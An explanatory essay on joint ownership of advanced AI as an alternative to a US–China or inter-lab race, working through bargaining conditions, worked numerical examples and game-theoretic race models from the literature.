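# Joint ownership of advanced AI as an alternative to racing: when rivals would choose it

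## What is joint ownership of an AI, and what does it compete with?

Joint ownership of an AI system means that two or more parties share control of the system and its benefits. The parties may be states, companies or private individuals. The idea matters most for advanced AI, which includes AGI, a system able to do nearly all human cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at that work. Two parties that could each build such a system can either build one together or build their own separately.

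In a race, each party speeds up, or spends less on safety, to reach powerful AI first. Two careful developers could in principle build separate systems without doing either, but the worry is that they won't. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would probably leave less time for the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its builders intend), divert resources from safety research, increase secrecy, and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on the safety work both need. If no third party is close behind, joint ownership would remove the reason to hurry, because the owners would no longer be rivals.

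### Critch's argument

Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and UC Berkeley, posed the problem in this form in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). He imagines two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. A couple who buy a household robot and give it conflicting orders face a small version of the same difficulty.

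A system with two owners needs a policy, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. Where the owners want different things, the policy has to be a compromise. If they can't agree closely enough on one, each may prefer a system of its own.

That preference determines whether a shared system is built. Unless each party finds what Critch calls "cooperative AI ownership" attractive enough, the parties go back to building rival machines and the shared one "will not exist in the first place", which makes the question of whose values it should serve moot.

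As bargaining over policy gets more difficult and complicated, the parties also become more likely to break off talks and build AI separately. Critch adds that easier bargaining makes cooperation more likely.

Critch makes this argument informally, in a few sentences of an introduction, and does not prove it. The paper's theorem is about how a shared system should weigh owners who hold different beliefs, and it assumes the owners are already choosing a policy together. The argument also assumes that institutions will have a large incentive to cooperate once they understand the risks and how much time safety takes. A government that thinks the risks are small has much less reason to share.

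"Moot" is perhaps a little strong, since whose values the AI follows is a large part of what makes an offer attractive. Still, a policy that weighted every living person equally might be fairer than anything two governments would sign, but no AI will ever run it if either government would rather race than accept it.

Engineers can ease the pressure to race by making powerful AI easier to share. If it is hard to share, a party that wants any say over its first uses has to get there first. If a system can take in the beliefs and values of several users, and several institutions can oversee it without much trouble, a party can have that say without winning. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, propose starting on such designs early. Their examples are mostly everyday ones, including office software that a team controls in place of a personal assistant for each member, household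 robots that a family directs together, and a web security system that several companies or nations share. They concede that making any of these viable may be a significant technical challenge. Antitrust law is another obstacle for companies, because rivals that share control of a product can use the arrangement to collude. A shareable system also removes only one motive for racing, since a company that wants the whole market or a state that wants the prestige still has a reason to go first.

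### What the owners share

Ownership includes several rights, and a joint project can divide each of them differently. Owners have the right to decide what the system does, which includes training it, changing it and switching it off. They also have the right to use it for their own purposes, and the right to its income, with the duty to bear its losses.

Two companies could each pay half the cost of a joint laboratory. A board on which they hold equal seats would decide what the laboratory trains. Each company would then put the resulting model into its own products and keep whatever those products earn, so the two would still compete for customers.

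In a merger, the two companies become one. Shareholders elect a single board, only the merged firm uses the system or sells access to it, and profits are divided in proportion to shareholdings. If the former owners of one company receive 60 percent of the stock, they can pick the entire board under simple majority voting. The former owners of the other company receive 40 percent of the profits but may have no say in decisions.

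A treaty consortium could deliberately separate financial shares from voting power. For example, two states might agree that one pays 70 percent of the cost and receives 70 percent of any income, but that each has a veto on the governing council. They might also agree that both may use the system for purposes listed in the treaty, such as medical research, but not for military purposes.

These rights stay fairly separate for a factory or a satellite, but they tend to merge for an AI that acts on its own, because its policy can determine who may use it and where the money goes. Critch's formal model accordingly doesn't treat use or income separately. In the model, the owners choose a policy, and numbers called priority weights describe how much the system counts each owner's interests. A state that accepts a generous share of the income but a weak say over the policy is therefore relying on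 its partner not to rewrite the policy later.

### Pauses, safety rules and access

Several other forms of cooperation sit close to joint ownership, and public debate often runs them together.

A pause temporarily stops developers from building separate systems. Pacing is milder, with developers slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. Neither changes who owns what, and the rivalry can resume when a pause ends. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that frontier developers openly complain that AI is moving too quickly and that none of them can slow down unless the others do. A pause addresses that complaint directly, while joint ownership does so indirectly, because partners in a single project don't have to outrun each other and can choose their own pace.

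Shared safety rules require less than joint ownership. Each party keeps building its own system at its own speed but accepts certain limits or tests. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in making the race safer without trusting China, sharing frontier models with it or slowing down. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, likewise think that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about.

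The talks so far fit that description. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese government's brief account adds little. If these guardrails take effect, they would constrain American and Chinese systems but leave each country owning its own.

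Giving a rival access to a finished model also differs from joint ownership, because the rival gets little beyond the use of that model. A company that sells access over the internet can cut a customer off. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, a rival can run its copy indefinitely, retrain it and build a business on it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases models this way. But the rival gets no vote on what DeepSeek trains next, and a serious competitor would want one because new models arrive within weeks of each other.

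### When a deal is possible

Negotiation theorists begin with each party's fallback, which is what it would get if the talks failed. They call this the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. An AI developer's fallback is what it expects from building alone, given its chance of finishing first and the chance that haste causes a disaster for everyone.

Some invented numbers help. Developer A is a little ahead of developer B. A expects building alone to be worth 45 to it, B expects 25, and a joint project would be worth 100 to the two together. The surplus is the value of the joint project minus the sum of the fallbacks:

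$$100 - (45 + 25) = 30$$

Out of 100, A will accept no less than 45 and B no less than 25, so A's share can be anywhere from 45 to 75. This is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that leave both at least as well off as their fallbacks.

These numbers can illustrate Critch's obstacles. Suppose A and B disagree about policy so badly that the compromise system is worth only 65 to them. The surplus is then −5, so the bargaining range is empty, however skilled the negotiators are. Now suppose the joint project is still worth 100 and the surplus would be split evenly, but delay and legal work during the talks would reduce each side's payoff by 16. Each side would gain only 15 from a deal, so neither opens talks, even though there are terms that would benefit both.

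Milder kinds of cooperation, such as common safety rules, can weaken the case for joint ownership when they succeed. Suppose A and B first agree on rules that make separate development safer, and their fallbacks rise to 55 and 40. Both are better off, but the surplus from joining drops from 30 to 5. The rules might also make talks about joint ownership easier, since parties that already inspect each other's work have less to find out. Which effect would dominate is hard to guess in advance.

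An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. This is a weaker property than it sounds. Handing all 100 to A is Pareto optimal, because anything B gained would have to come out of A's part, yet B would refuse and take its 25. Critch makes the same observation about policies: an AI that serves one player and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal, and no one would expect two nations to agree on it. An acceptable policy has to meet a separate condition, that each party expects at least its fallback:

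$$\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi] \ge d_j \quad \text{for } j = 1, 2$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $U^j$ measures how good an outcome is for party $j$, $d_j$ is that party's fallback on the same scale, and $\mathbb{E}^j$ is the average that party $j$ expects. The condition doesn't require a common unit for adding up gains, which two governments would not have (the 100 above is a convenience). The superscript on $\mathbb{E}^j$ means that each party judges the offer by its own beliefs, so a party that overrates its chances of winning alone will turn down offers it ought to take. Critch's theorem leaves this condition out, and Critch lists it first among open problems ordered from easiest to hardest.

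### The contenders in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the leading public models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general ability into one index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports the latest scores: 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 each for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place. The three American companies' relative positions shift quickly. Google's best model on the index was eight points behind the leader in late October and is now three behind.

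How far the Chinese companies are behind depends on the measure. When Artificial Analysis made its index harder in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12. 祁 thinks the new test exposes weaknesses that older ones missed. The gap looks small in blind votes by users, which measure taste more than ability. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) has Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 and the best Chinese model at 1488, which under the usual formula for such ratings means users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

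A joint project among the three American companies would therefore bring together near equals, while one between the United States and China would join a leader to a follower some months behind. China also has more competing developers. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) names Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong developers that take turns in the lead. An American company that signed with one of them would still be racing the others, so a deal with China would probably need the Chinese state as a party.

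## When is a share of one system worth more than a chance of winning alone?

A party that joins a shared project trades its chance of owning everything for a fixed share. Whether the trade is good depends on how likely the party was to win and how much safer the joint project would be than a race.

### The condition for a deal

Suppose A and B are each trying to build the first very powerful AI. The prize is worth $V$ to whoever controls it, and the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the system, is worth zero to both. It happens with probability $r_R$ if they race and $r_J$ if they build the system together. Party $i$ (either of them) thinks it would win a race with probability $p_i$. To collect the prize it has to win and the world has to escape catastrophe, so racing is worth

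$$(1-r_R)\,p_i V$$

A share $s_i$ of the joint project is worth $s_i(1-r_J)V$. The party will therefore accept a share only if

$$s_i \ge p_i\,\frac{1-r_R}{1-r_J}$$

The two shares add up to one, so A and B can find a division that suits both only if

$$p_A + p_B \le \frac{1-r_J}{1-r_R}$$

The left side is the parties' combined confidence, which equals 1 when they agree about the odds. The right side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a joint project divided by the chance of avoiding it in a race. This ratio is above 1 whenever the joint project is safer. So if the joint project is safer and the parties agree on the odds, some deal is always available, even when one of them is almost sure to win a race.

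The reasoning comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats a war as a lottery that state A wins with probability $p$, at a cost of $c_A$ to itself and $c_B$ to its enemy, state B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than $p - c_A$ to war, and B prefers any that gives A less than $p + c_B$. Because fighting is costly, there is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. In Fearon's example, two players can divide \$100 between them or pay \$20 each to fight, with even odds of taking everything. Fighting has an expected value of \$30 for each player, so both prefer any split from \$31–\$69 to \$69–\$31.

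Fearon can assume that war does damage, but the claim that a race is more dangerous than a joint project needs an argument. The usual one is that rivals push each other to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs whose haste endangers all of them, and finds that they go faster than they would if they were maximising their joint profit. In its numerical example, a racing lab will slow down only if doing so returns at least 8.3 percent a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for only about 0.25 points of that, ignoring the danger to other labs for another 0.5, and the contest itself for 7.5. Joint ownership removes the part due to the contest unless a third developer is close behind, in which case $r_J$ might not be much lower than $r_R$.

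If catastrophe is equally likely under joint ownership and racing, the right side of the condition is 1 however high the risk, so the danger gives nobody a reason to join. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that risk cancels out in a similar way in the choice of when to deploy a system.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, the prize is worth 100, and the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent in a race and 10 percent in a joint project. If both parties give A a 60 percent chance of winning the race and B a 40 percent chance, racing is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 to A and 28 to B. The joint project is worth 90, which is 20 more than the combined value of racing. A needs at least 46.7 percent of the project (42/90) and B needs at least 31.1 percent (28/90). They can bargain over the remaining 22 percent.

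Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6. They can't both be right, but each acts on its own estimate. Their fallbacks are then 56 and 42, which total 98, so no division of 90 can give both sides at least their fallback. A deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and here they add up to 1.4.

Fearon makes the same point with the \$100. If both players are sure of winning, each values the fight at \$80 and no split will satisfy both. Following the economist John Harsanyi, Fearon adds that fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds. Conflicting odds therefore mean that one party knows something the other doesn't, or that someone is reasoning badly. With a technology this new, honest and well-informed people could easily reach different odds.

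How much over-optimism a deal can survive depends on how much danger racing adds, which nobody knows well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the danger at 15 percent for a race and zero for a complete pause. The 15 percent is based on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers were not specifically estimating the risk of a race between two states, so the number is a rough stand-in. If a joint project were as safe as a pause, the limit on the rivals' combined confidence in winning would be 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Two rivals who each gave themselves a 60 percent chance would exceed it, with a total of 1.2.

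The surplus also depends heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. Suppose the loser can still finish its own system and get 20 from it, provided there is no catastrophe. A's fallback then rises to 47.6 and B's to 36.4, for a total of 84, and the surplus shrinks from 20 to 6. The surplus would disappear if the loser got more than about 28.6.

In this version, the second system adds new value, so a safe race produces 120 in total. If the loser's 20 instead comes out of the winner's 100, for example because the two split a market, the fallbacks still total 70 and the surplus stays at 20. Two American companies selling similar models are probably closer to this second case. But if two governments each want a system under their own control, the second system may have value that a shared one can't replace.

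### Costs, caution and dislike

Building one system instead of two saves money. If each party still had to spend 15 on a race, while the joint project would cost 20 in total, the fallbacks would drop to 27 and 13 and the joint project would be worth 70 after costs, raising the surplus to 30. Even the two optimists could then agree, though only just, since their fallbacks would total 68. Only future spending counts, because a company that has already paid for its data centres can't save that money by merging.

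Pooling might also make the system better. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), any two racers can sign a deal to share computing power and know-how, which multiplies their combined value by a factor $k$. In the deal condition, $k$ multiplies the right-hand side. A gain of 10 percent would lift the limit from 1.29 to 1.41, again barely enough for the optimists. But the model assumes $k$, and to achieve it the partners have to agree on who owns the intellectual property and set up ways to check on each other.

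So far A and B have cared only about their average payoff. A cautious party would rather have half the prize for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. A common way to represent this caution is to value a prize at the square root of its size, so that a prize four times as large is only twice as good. With agreed odds of 0.6 and 0.4, A would then settle for 22 percent of the joint project and B for 10 percent. The optimists would settle for 39 and 22 percent, which still leaves more than a third of the project to divide. Fearon thinks most leaders are at least a little cautious about losing wars, though Hitler may have been an exception. We would naturally expect the same caution from a state that could lose its independence in a race, but the founder of a company may be more willing to gamble.

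Dislike of the other side's values can strengthen or weaken the case for joint ownership. Suppose A and B each fear domination and rate losing at −50 instead of zero. Their fallbacks drop to 28 and 7, a joint project is still worth 90, and the surplus rises to 55. Suppose instead that each resents the other's gains, losing half a point for every point the other gets. The fallbacks are again 28 and 7, but the joint project is now worth only 45 because each resents the other's share, and the surplus falls to 10. Resentment and over-optimism together are worse than either alone. When A and B put their own odds of winning at 0.8 and 0.6, resentment increases the shortfall from 8 to 32.

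| Illustrative case | A's fallback | B's fallback | Joint project | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed odds of 0.6 and 0.4 | 42 | 28 | 90 | 20 |
| Each side's own odds, 0.8 and 0.6 | 56 | 42 | 90 | −8 |
| Loser still gets 20 | 47.6 | 36.4 | 90 | 6 |
| Race costs 15 each, joint project 20 in all | 27 | 13 | 70 | 30 |
| Each fears domination | 28 | 7 | 90 | 55 |
| Each resents the other's gains | 28 | 7 | 45 | 10 |

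In the last two cases, A and B both prefer catastrophe (0) to losing (−50). People have held such views. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

### Is racing a bad bet even for the selfish?

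Several writers argue that even a purely self-interested state should want to avoid a race. Goldstein and Salib (2025) wrote *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* in response to alarm in Washington after DeepSeek matched some recent American models. They compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets \$50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent back at the starting line, may as well run, but if both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

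If the parties care only about average outcomes, how evenly matched they are makes no difference to whether a deal exists. In the worked example, the fallbacks are 35 and 35 at even odds, and 63 and 7 at odds of 0.9 and 0.1, so they add up to 70 either way. Goldstein and Salib's conclusion that near-equals have more to gain depends on caution, as they say themselves. It holds under the square-root rule, where the parties' minimum shares add up to 30 percent of the project at even odds but 50 percent when one party is a nine-to-one favourite.

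Rivals also have a reason to share one system even if they aren't cautious. If each step ahead is worth more than the last, as it would be if AI sped up its own development, a party far in front gains a lot from pressing on. But near a tie, the first steps ahead are worth little, and the rival can cancel them by spending as much.

Roussel and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that states are most tempted to race when they are closely matched. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and racing is faster but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose two equal states are in a winner-take-all contest, and there is little doubt about what it takes to win. By their formulas, a state that expects its rival to pause will also pause only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it expects its rival to race, the threshold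 rises to about 8.9 times.

I think the two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Goldstein and Salib ask whether both rivals would gain from agreeing not to race, while Roussel and colleagues ask whether each would then keep the agreement. When the rivals are nearly even, a deal is worth most to cautious parties, but both have a strong reason to cheat on it. A joint project helps prevent cheating only if neither owner can run a second project in secret.

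Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main reason to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, also makes racing dangerous. A rival that saw the United States getting close would have good reason to bomb its data centres or steal its work. Successful theft would erase the lead, but making theft impossible would make war more likely. A decisive advantage would also probably require AI to improve very suddenly, which is when it would be hardest to control. Whoever controlled such a system could also overpower their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy.

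In the deal condition, the first two dangers raise $r_R$. If the threat of war raised it from 30 to 40 percent, the limit on combined confidence would rise from 1.29 to 1.5, and even the optimists could make a deal. The third danger is a weaker reason for joint ownership, because a jointly owned superintelligence would also put enormous power in a few hands.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0, assuming the table lists the column player's payoff first. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

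That bar is very low because a lone racer gets a payoff of only 2. Katzke and Futerman justify this by assuming that states mainly want to survive, yet they also give an example in which a state concerned with survival builds anyway. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it and a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it holds off, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because that gives it the lower chance of the worst outcome.

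The example leaves out the option of a joint project, which would change the answer if the project had less than a 10 percent chance of ending in the worst outcome, counting betrayal by the partner as well as loss of control. The example also treats Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. If both parties shared Compton's priorities, rating catastrophe at −100 and losing at zero, the surplus in the worked example would rise from 20 to 60, and the optimists' shortfall of 8 would become a surplus of 32.

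*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept and revises them in stages. Each number is one party's payoff, and only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Races alone | Rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
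| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further gains | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The last row is a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's.

The second row makes a race worse for everyone but gives neither party a reason to stop, since racing still has the higher payoff whatever the other party does. In the third row, racing alone only ties with mutual restraint, but racing is still never the worse choice. Only the fourth row changes this, by assuming that the parties can cooperate well enough to get more than 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend this assumption partly on the grounds that cooperation would limit the dangers of AI and might make war less likely. But much of the dispute is over whether rivals can get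 those gains.

The third row rests on doubts about how much winning is worth. Being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate a nuclear power, and a rival can steal a model, copy much of its ability by studying its answers, or sabotage the next one. If so, being left behind should also be worth more than zero, but the table keeps it at zero. If it were worth more than 1, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival does. But a better outcome for the loser can shrink the surplus from joint ownership, as it did when the loser got an extra 20, so doubts about dominance are a better argument for slowing down than for sharing a system.

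An obvious objection is that the rival may race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain of that. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state which starts racing makes its rival more likely to do the same. As late as October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, argued that China did not appear to be racing to superintelligence. It also notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing.

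### What a confident leader would answer

American politicians mostly talk as though they are in a race and intend to win it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties, including Senator Ted Cruz's advice to beat China by outracing it in innovation. President Trump says the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead.

A leader that expects to win may still gain from a deal. At agreed odds of 0.9 and 0.1, it should accept any share above 70 percent, and the follower should accept any share above 7.8 percent. But the follower has to agree that it is losing. If it still gives itself a 40 percent chance, the two sides expect 63 and 28 from racing, a total of 91, and no split of a joint project worth 90 can satisfy both. The follower may also want a real say over the system on top of a small share of the income, and a leader that feels sure of winning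 has little reason to grant that say.

The leader may also doubt the danger. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the case against racing depends on catastrophe being likely and bad enough to outweigh the gains from winning, and on decision-makers taking this into account. A leader can reject either claim. One sceptic is Fearon, whose theory of war underlies the deal condition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports his doubt that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of, and replies that viruses were once hard to conceive of too.

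A deal is still possible when only one side doubts that racing is more dangerous. Suppose A thinks a race is no more dangerous than a joint project, while B puts the risk of disaster at 30 percent in a race and 10 percent in a joint project. If both agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning the race and B has a 0.4 chance, A will want at least 60 percent of the joint project and B will accept 31.1 percent. These shares total less than 100 percent, so they can make a deal. But if A raises its estimate of its own chance to 0.7, the shares total more than 100 percent. If both sides doubt the extra danger, a deal requires that their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1, so the slightest over-optimism is enough to prevent it.

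A more careful leader might accept that AI is dangerous but deny that going slower makes it safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the argument that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may need their help with the research, so a slower project would also learn more slowly. They answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next arrives. Many of the dangers are also political, and legislatures and diplomats don't work faster when AI development speeds up. A lab that finds its system unsafe must also be able to stop, and a race makes that harder. I find this persuasive, but it shows only that $r_R$ is higher than $r_J$, and how much disagreement is tolerable depends on the size of the gap.

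The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a lead is itself a safety measure, because a country that is well ahead can use some of its lead to make AI safe and then negotiate from strength. If that worked, a race with a clear leader would be nearly as safe as a joint project, and most of the surplus from a joint project would vanish. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that China might go to war before the United States finished, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way. The lead also has to be long enough to leave time for safety work. The United States might have such a lead over China, but none of the three leading American companies has much of a lead over the others.

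## What do models of AI races say about the alternative to joining?

The deal condition takes the chance of winning a race and the danger of racing as given. Modellers use race models to try to derive such numbers from the choices rivals would make. They specify the players, their options and the value each player places on every outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would want to change only its own choice. A player's payoff in that equilibrium is its fallback.

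In a trust dilemma, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, so each player's fallback depends on which one the players expect if talks fail. Much of the difference between the models is in whether restraint is possible at all.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the first formal model of an AI race. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

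The maximum $\mu$ determines how much capability matters. When $\mu$ is large, teams differ so much in capability that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But it also makes its AI riskier by $\varepsilon$ in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

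$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Two teams with full enmity and $\mu = 1$ choose $s = 0.5$, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Each team's fallback is worth 0.25, because it has a 50% chance of building the AI, which then has a 50% chance of working. With five teams, safety drops to 0.2. If the two teams' enmity is only 0.5, they choose complete safety.

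Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The risks below follow from their formulas, with full enmity and $\mu = 2$.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When all teams have full information, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how much care it can take. Suppose it leads the next team by $\Delta$ and chooses safety level $s$. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$, which would be worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. These are equal at $s = \Delta/e$, so the leader can't take more care than that without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it, and a team with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions.

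When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks. A weak team is likely to win only if all the teams are weak, which is less likely when there are more of them, so adding teams can reduce the danger even though it usually increases it. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, the risk drops from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. When enmity is low, it can also be safer for capabilities to be public. For two teams with $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, the risk is 42 percent when all capabilities are public and 56 percent when they are private.

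Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, since joint projects reduce both enmity and the number of competitors. Their formulas don't cover a single team, but a lone team has no reason to skimp on safety because it wins whatever it does. In the example where each of two teams had a fallback of 0.25, a merged team would be worth 1, which is 0.5 more than the two fallbacks combined. That surplus is surely too high, because it assumes that enough care removes all the danger.

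Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result about the number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes AGI more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation helps in some environments. But giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, so a merger that attracted a lot of new investment could undo some of the delay gained by reducing the number of competitors.

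### Deploying at a loss

The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concerns a later moment, when two players could each deploy an AGI and have to decide whether to go first. A working system is worth $V$, and it works with probability $\pi$, which grows with the time spent on safety research. Failure costs each player $D$, whoever caused it. Deployment costs the leader $I$, and the follower gets a share $S$ of the prize. Their payoffs are

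$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The expected cost of catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both lines. It therefore drops out when a player compares leading with following.

In a winner-take-all contest ($S = 0$) with $\pi = 0.8$, $D = 200$ and $I = 10$, leading beats following once $V$ exceeds 12.5, but deployment makes an expected profit only once $V$ exceeds 62.5. The range between these values is the "suicide region". At $V = 40$, for example, a player expects to lose 18 by deploying and 40 by letting its rival deploy.

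The outcome is worse still if $V$ starts low and grows. Each player wants to deploy just before the other, so one of them deploys as soon as $V$ reaches 12.5. At that point leading and following are both worth −40, so each player's fallback is −40.

Doubling $D$ leaves the trigger at 12.5 but raises the break-even value from 62.5 to 112.5, so the suicide region widens. For the same reason, if a limited accident convinced both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, they would not slow down, and they could even speed up if each considered itself the more careful one. Suppose a player gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. Letting the rival go first then adds 0.1 × 200 = 20 to the expected loss from catastrophe. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would launch even a system that would earn it nothing.

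These results depend on the model's assumption that if one player waits, its rival deploys at once. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −18 and far better than −40. *Strategic Preemption* takes the rival's acceleration as the default, on the grounds that the race is already under way. The model therefore gives good reason to fear a race in its last stage, but it doesn't show whether two rivals could have agreed to hold off.

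### When restraint is also stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) restore that possibility in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. One is certain to reach AGI first and gets $A$, while the other gets $B$. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by $c$.

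A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains $(0.5 - x)(A - B)$ and loses $c$. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma; if it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which the study calls a coordination game. With $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.2$, the gain is 24. One country's payoffs at two levels of danger are as follows.

| Cost of acceleration | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | Rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
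|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 10$ | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
| $c = 30$ | 60 | 54 | 6 | 30 |

Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large $c$ becomes, because once one side has accelerated, the cost arises whatever the other does. The cancellation in the deployment game happens for the same reason. A high $c$ makes restraint an equilibrium too.

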